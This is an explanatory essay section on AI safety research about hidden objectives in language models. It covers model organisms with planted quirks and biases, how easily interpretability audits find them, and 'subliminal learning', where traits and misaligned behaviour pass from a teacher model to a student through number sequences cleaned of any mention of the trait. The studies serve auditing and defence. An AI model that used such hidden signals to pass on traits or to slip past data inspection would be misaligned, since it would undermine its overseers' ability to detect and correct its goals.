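A planted objective gives researchers a known answer to check against, but it may be easier to find than a natural one. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after training on one narrow subject. The change in the models' internal activity revealed the subject, even on the first few words of unrelated web text. An investigating model with access to these traces was over 30 times better at identifying specific details than one that could only send prompts. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces.

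In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used several training methods to plant the same three harmless quirks in models, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but interpretability tools still found the quirk much more easily in some models than in others. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers worked them into the developers' original training data or passed them on through another model's answers. These methods are arguably closer to how a model would acquire an unintended behavior.

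Planting a behavior in a model can also make the behavior harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, reexamined 19 models with planted quirks. The logit lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge. So an audit of a model that training has damaged could understate what the tool can do.

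Wang and colleagues also planted three biases that are much closer to dataset biases. One made a model favor a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis in women, another linked youth to aggressive treatment, and the third linked Asian patients to low doses. Again, how well the investigator found the biases depended on how much the training had damaged the model. Because the researchers planted these biases, even realistic ones can't show how often ordinary training produces such biases or goals.

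### Traits passed on through numbers

Searching the training data helped the teams find the planted objective, but a model can also pick up a trait from data that don't seem to mention it. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues showed this in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for an animal, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then removed anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student often acquired the preference, which they call subliminal learning. They also passed on misaligned behavior this way, and used code and written reasoning as well as numbers.

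The effect seemed to require a student that started from the same base model as the teacher. Their explanation can be illustrated with a very simple model whose output for an input *x* is the weighted sum *x* · θ. The student starts with weights θ, and the teacher has weights θ + δ, where δ is the change that produced the trait. Training the student to match the teacher's output for *x* changes its weights by

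η(*x* · δ)*x*,

where η is a small positive number. Multiplying this by δ shows how far the student moves in the direction of the trait:

η(*x* · δ)².

A square is never negative, so imitating the teacher on any input moves the student toward the trait or leaves it where it was. If the student starts with different weights θ′, the result is η(*x* · (θ + δ − θ′))(*x* · δ), which can be negative. Large language models are far more complicated, but Cloud and colleagues prove a similar result for them under certain conditions.

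*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) also found the effect in an independent test. In one case, a Qwen model named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers about politicians after training on number sequences from a teacher that favored him, compared with about 0.06% after training on ordinary number sequences. But Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favored those animals, and a Ministral model showed almost no effect.

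The signal can be very hard to detect. A simple classifier for distinguishing the sequences of a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones had an AUC of 0.53, where 0.50 is chance.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that a shared base model isn't strictly necessary for subliminal learning in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They counted the students that ended up with a stronger preference for the target animal than every student in a control group. The table gives the share of students that met this test and the median gain in the animal's probability among them. The Pythia and OLMo models in the table are small and openly documented.

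| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

All five shares are well above chance, but the effect is much weaker between different models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that the student learns an internal direction that produces the trait, and finds that much of this direction is specific to one model, which may explain the weaker effect.

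To test what carries the signal, Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies but no meaningful order. This preserved 40–92% of the effect in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. A slight preference for certain numbers can therefore produce some of the effect, much as an annotator's slight preference for certain words can bias a dataset. Earlier studies of models trained to follow instructions found that similar changes removed most of the effect, so the result may not apply to chatbots.

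Ordinary language can carry a trait too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models trained on faithful paraphrases of unrelated text, but only two of the five animal preferences transferred strongly. The experiments don't fully rule out slight differences in meaning between the paraphrases.

These experiments weaken any assurance based on reading the training data. They don't show that training creates hidden goals by itself, because the researchers gave the teacher its trait. Liking pandas also barely counts as a goal, since the usual test only asks the student to name its favorite animal.

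### How far does the inference go?

Shortcuts can warn us about hidden goals even if BERT has no goals, because a good score shows only that what a system learned agrees with the intended rule on the cases tested. Langosco and colleagues argue that a system can learn a wrong goal when its training is varied enough to produce robust skills and some proxy correlates with the intended goal during training. Both conditions are common in realistic tasks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the coin experiment to argue that specifying the reward perfectly isn't enough to prevent a system from learning a wrong goal.

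Finding such a proxy may also be harder than finding a dataset bias. NLI researchers have a label for every example and can count every word, but they still have no complete list of cues. Passing a test for one proxy goal would be little evidence about the others, just as a good score on HANS doesn't show whether a model uses the word "sleeping" as a cue. Training against one proxy might leave a system with another, just as debiased BERT models switched to the hidden cue.

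The counterargument is that this evidence shows only that we are uncertain what a system has learned, not that it has learned a goal. Models pick up shortcuts largely because they are easy to learn. A hidden goal that guides long plans is much more complex than a reaction to the word "not", so a tendency to learn easy rules could make such goals less likely. The coin experiment also suggests that a little variety in training can do much to prevent a system from learning the wrong rule.

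That objection is convincing for classifiers but weaker for systems that developers already train to plan. Such a system already has the planning machinery, and Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal. Evidence about shortcuts is therefore relevant to which goal a planning system might learn, but has almost no bearing on whether a system plans.

Testing for planning requires a different experiment. In CoinRun, for example, researchers could block the direct path so that the agent had to go left first to reach the right-hand end. An agent that had only learned to press "right" would get stuck, while one trying to reach the end would turn around.
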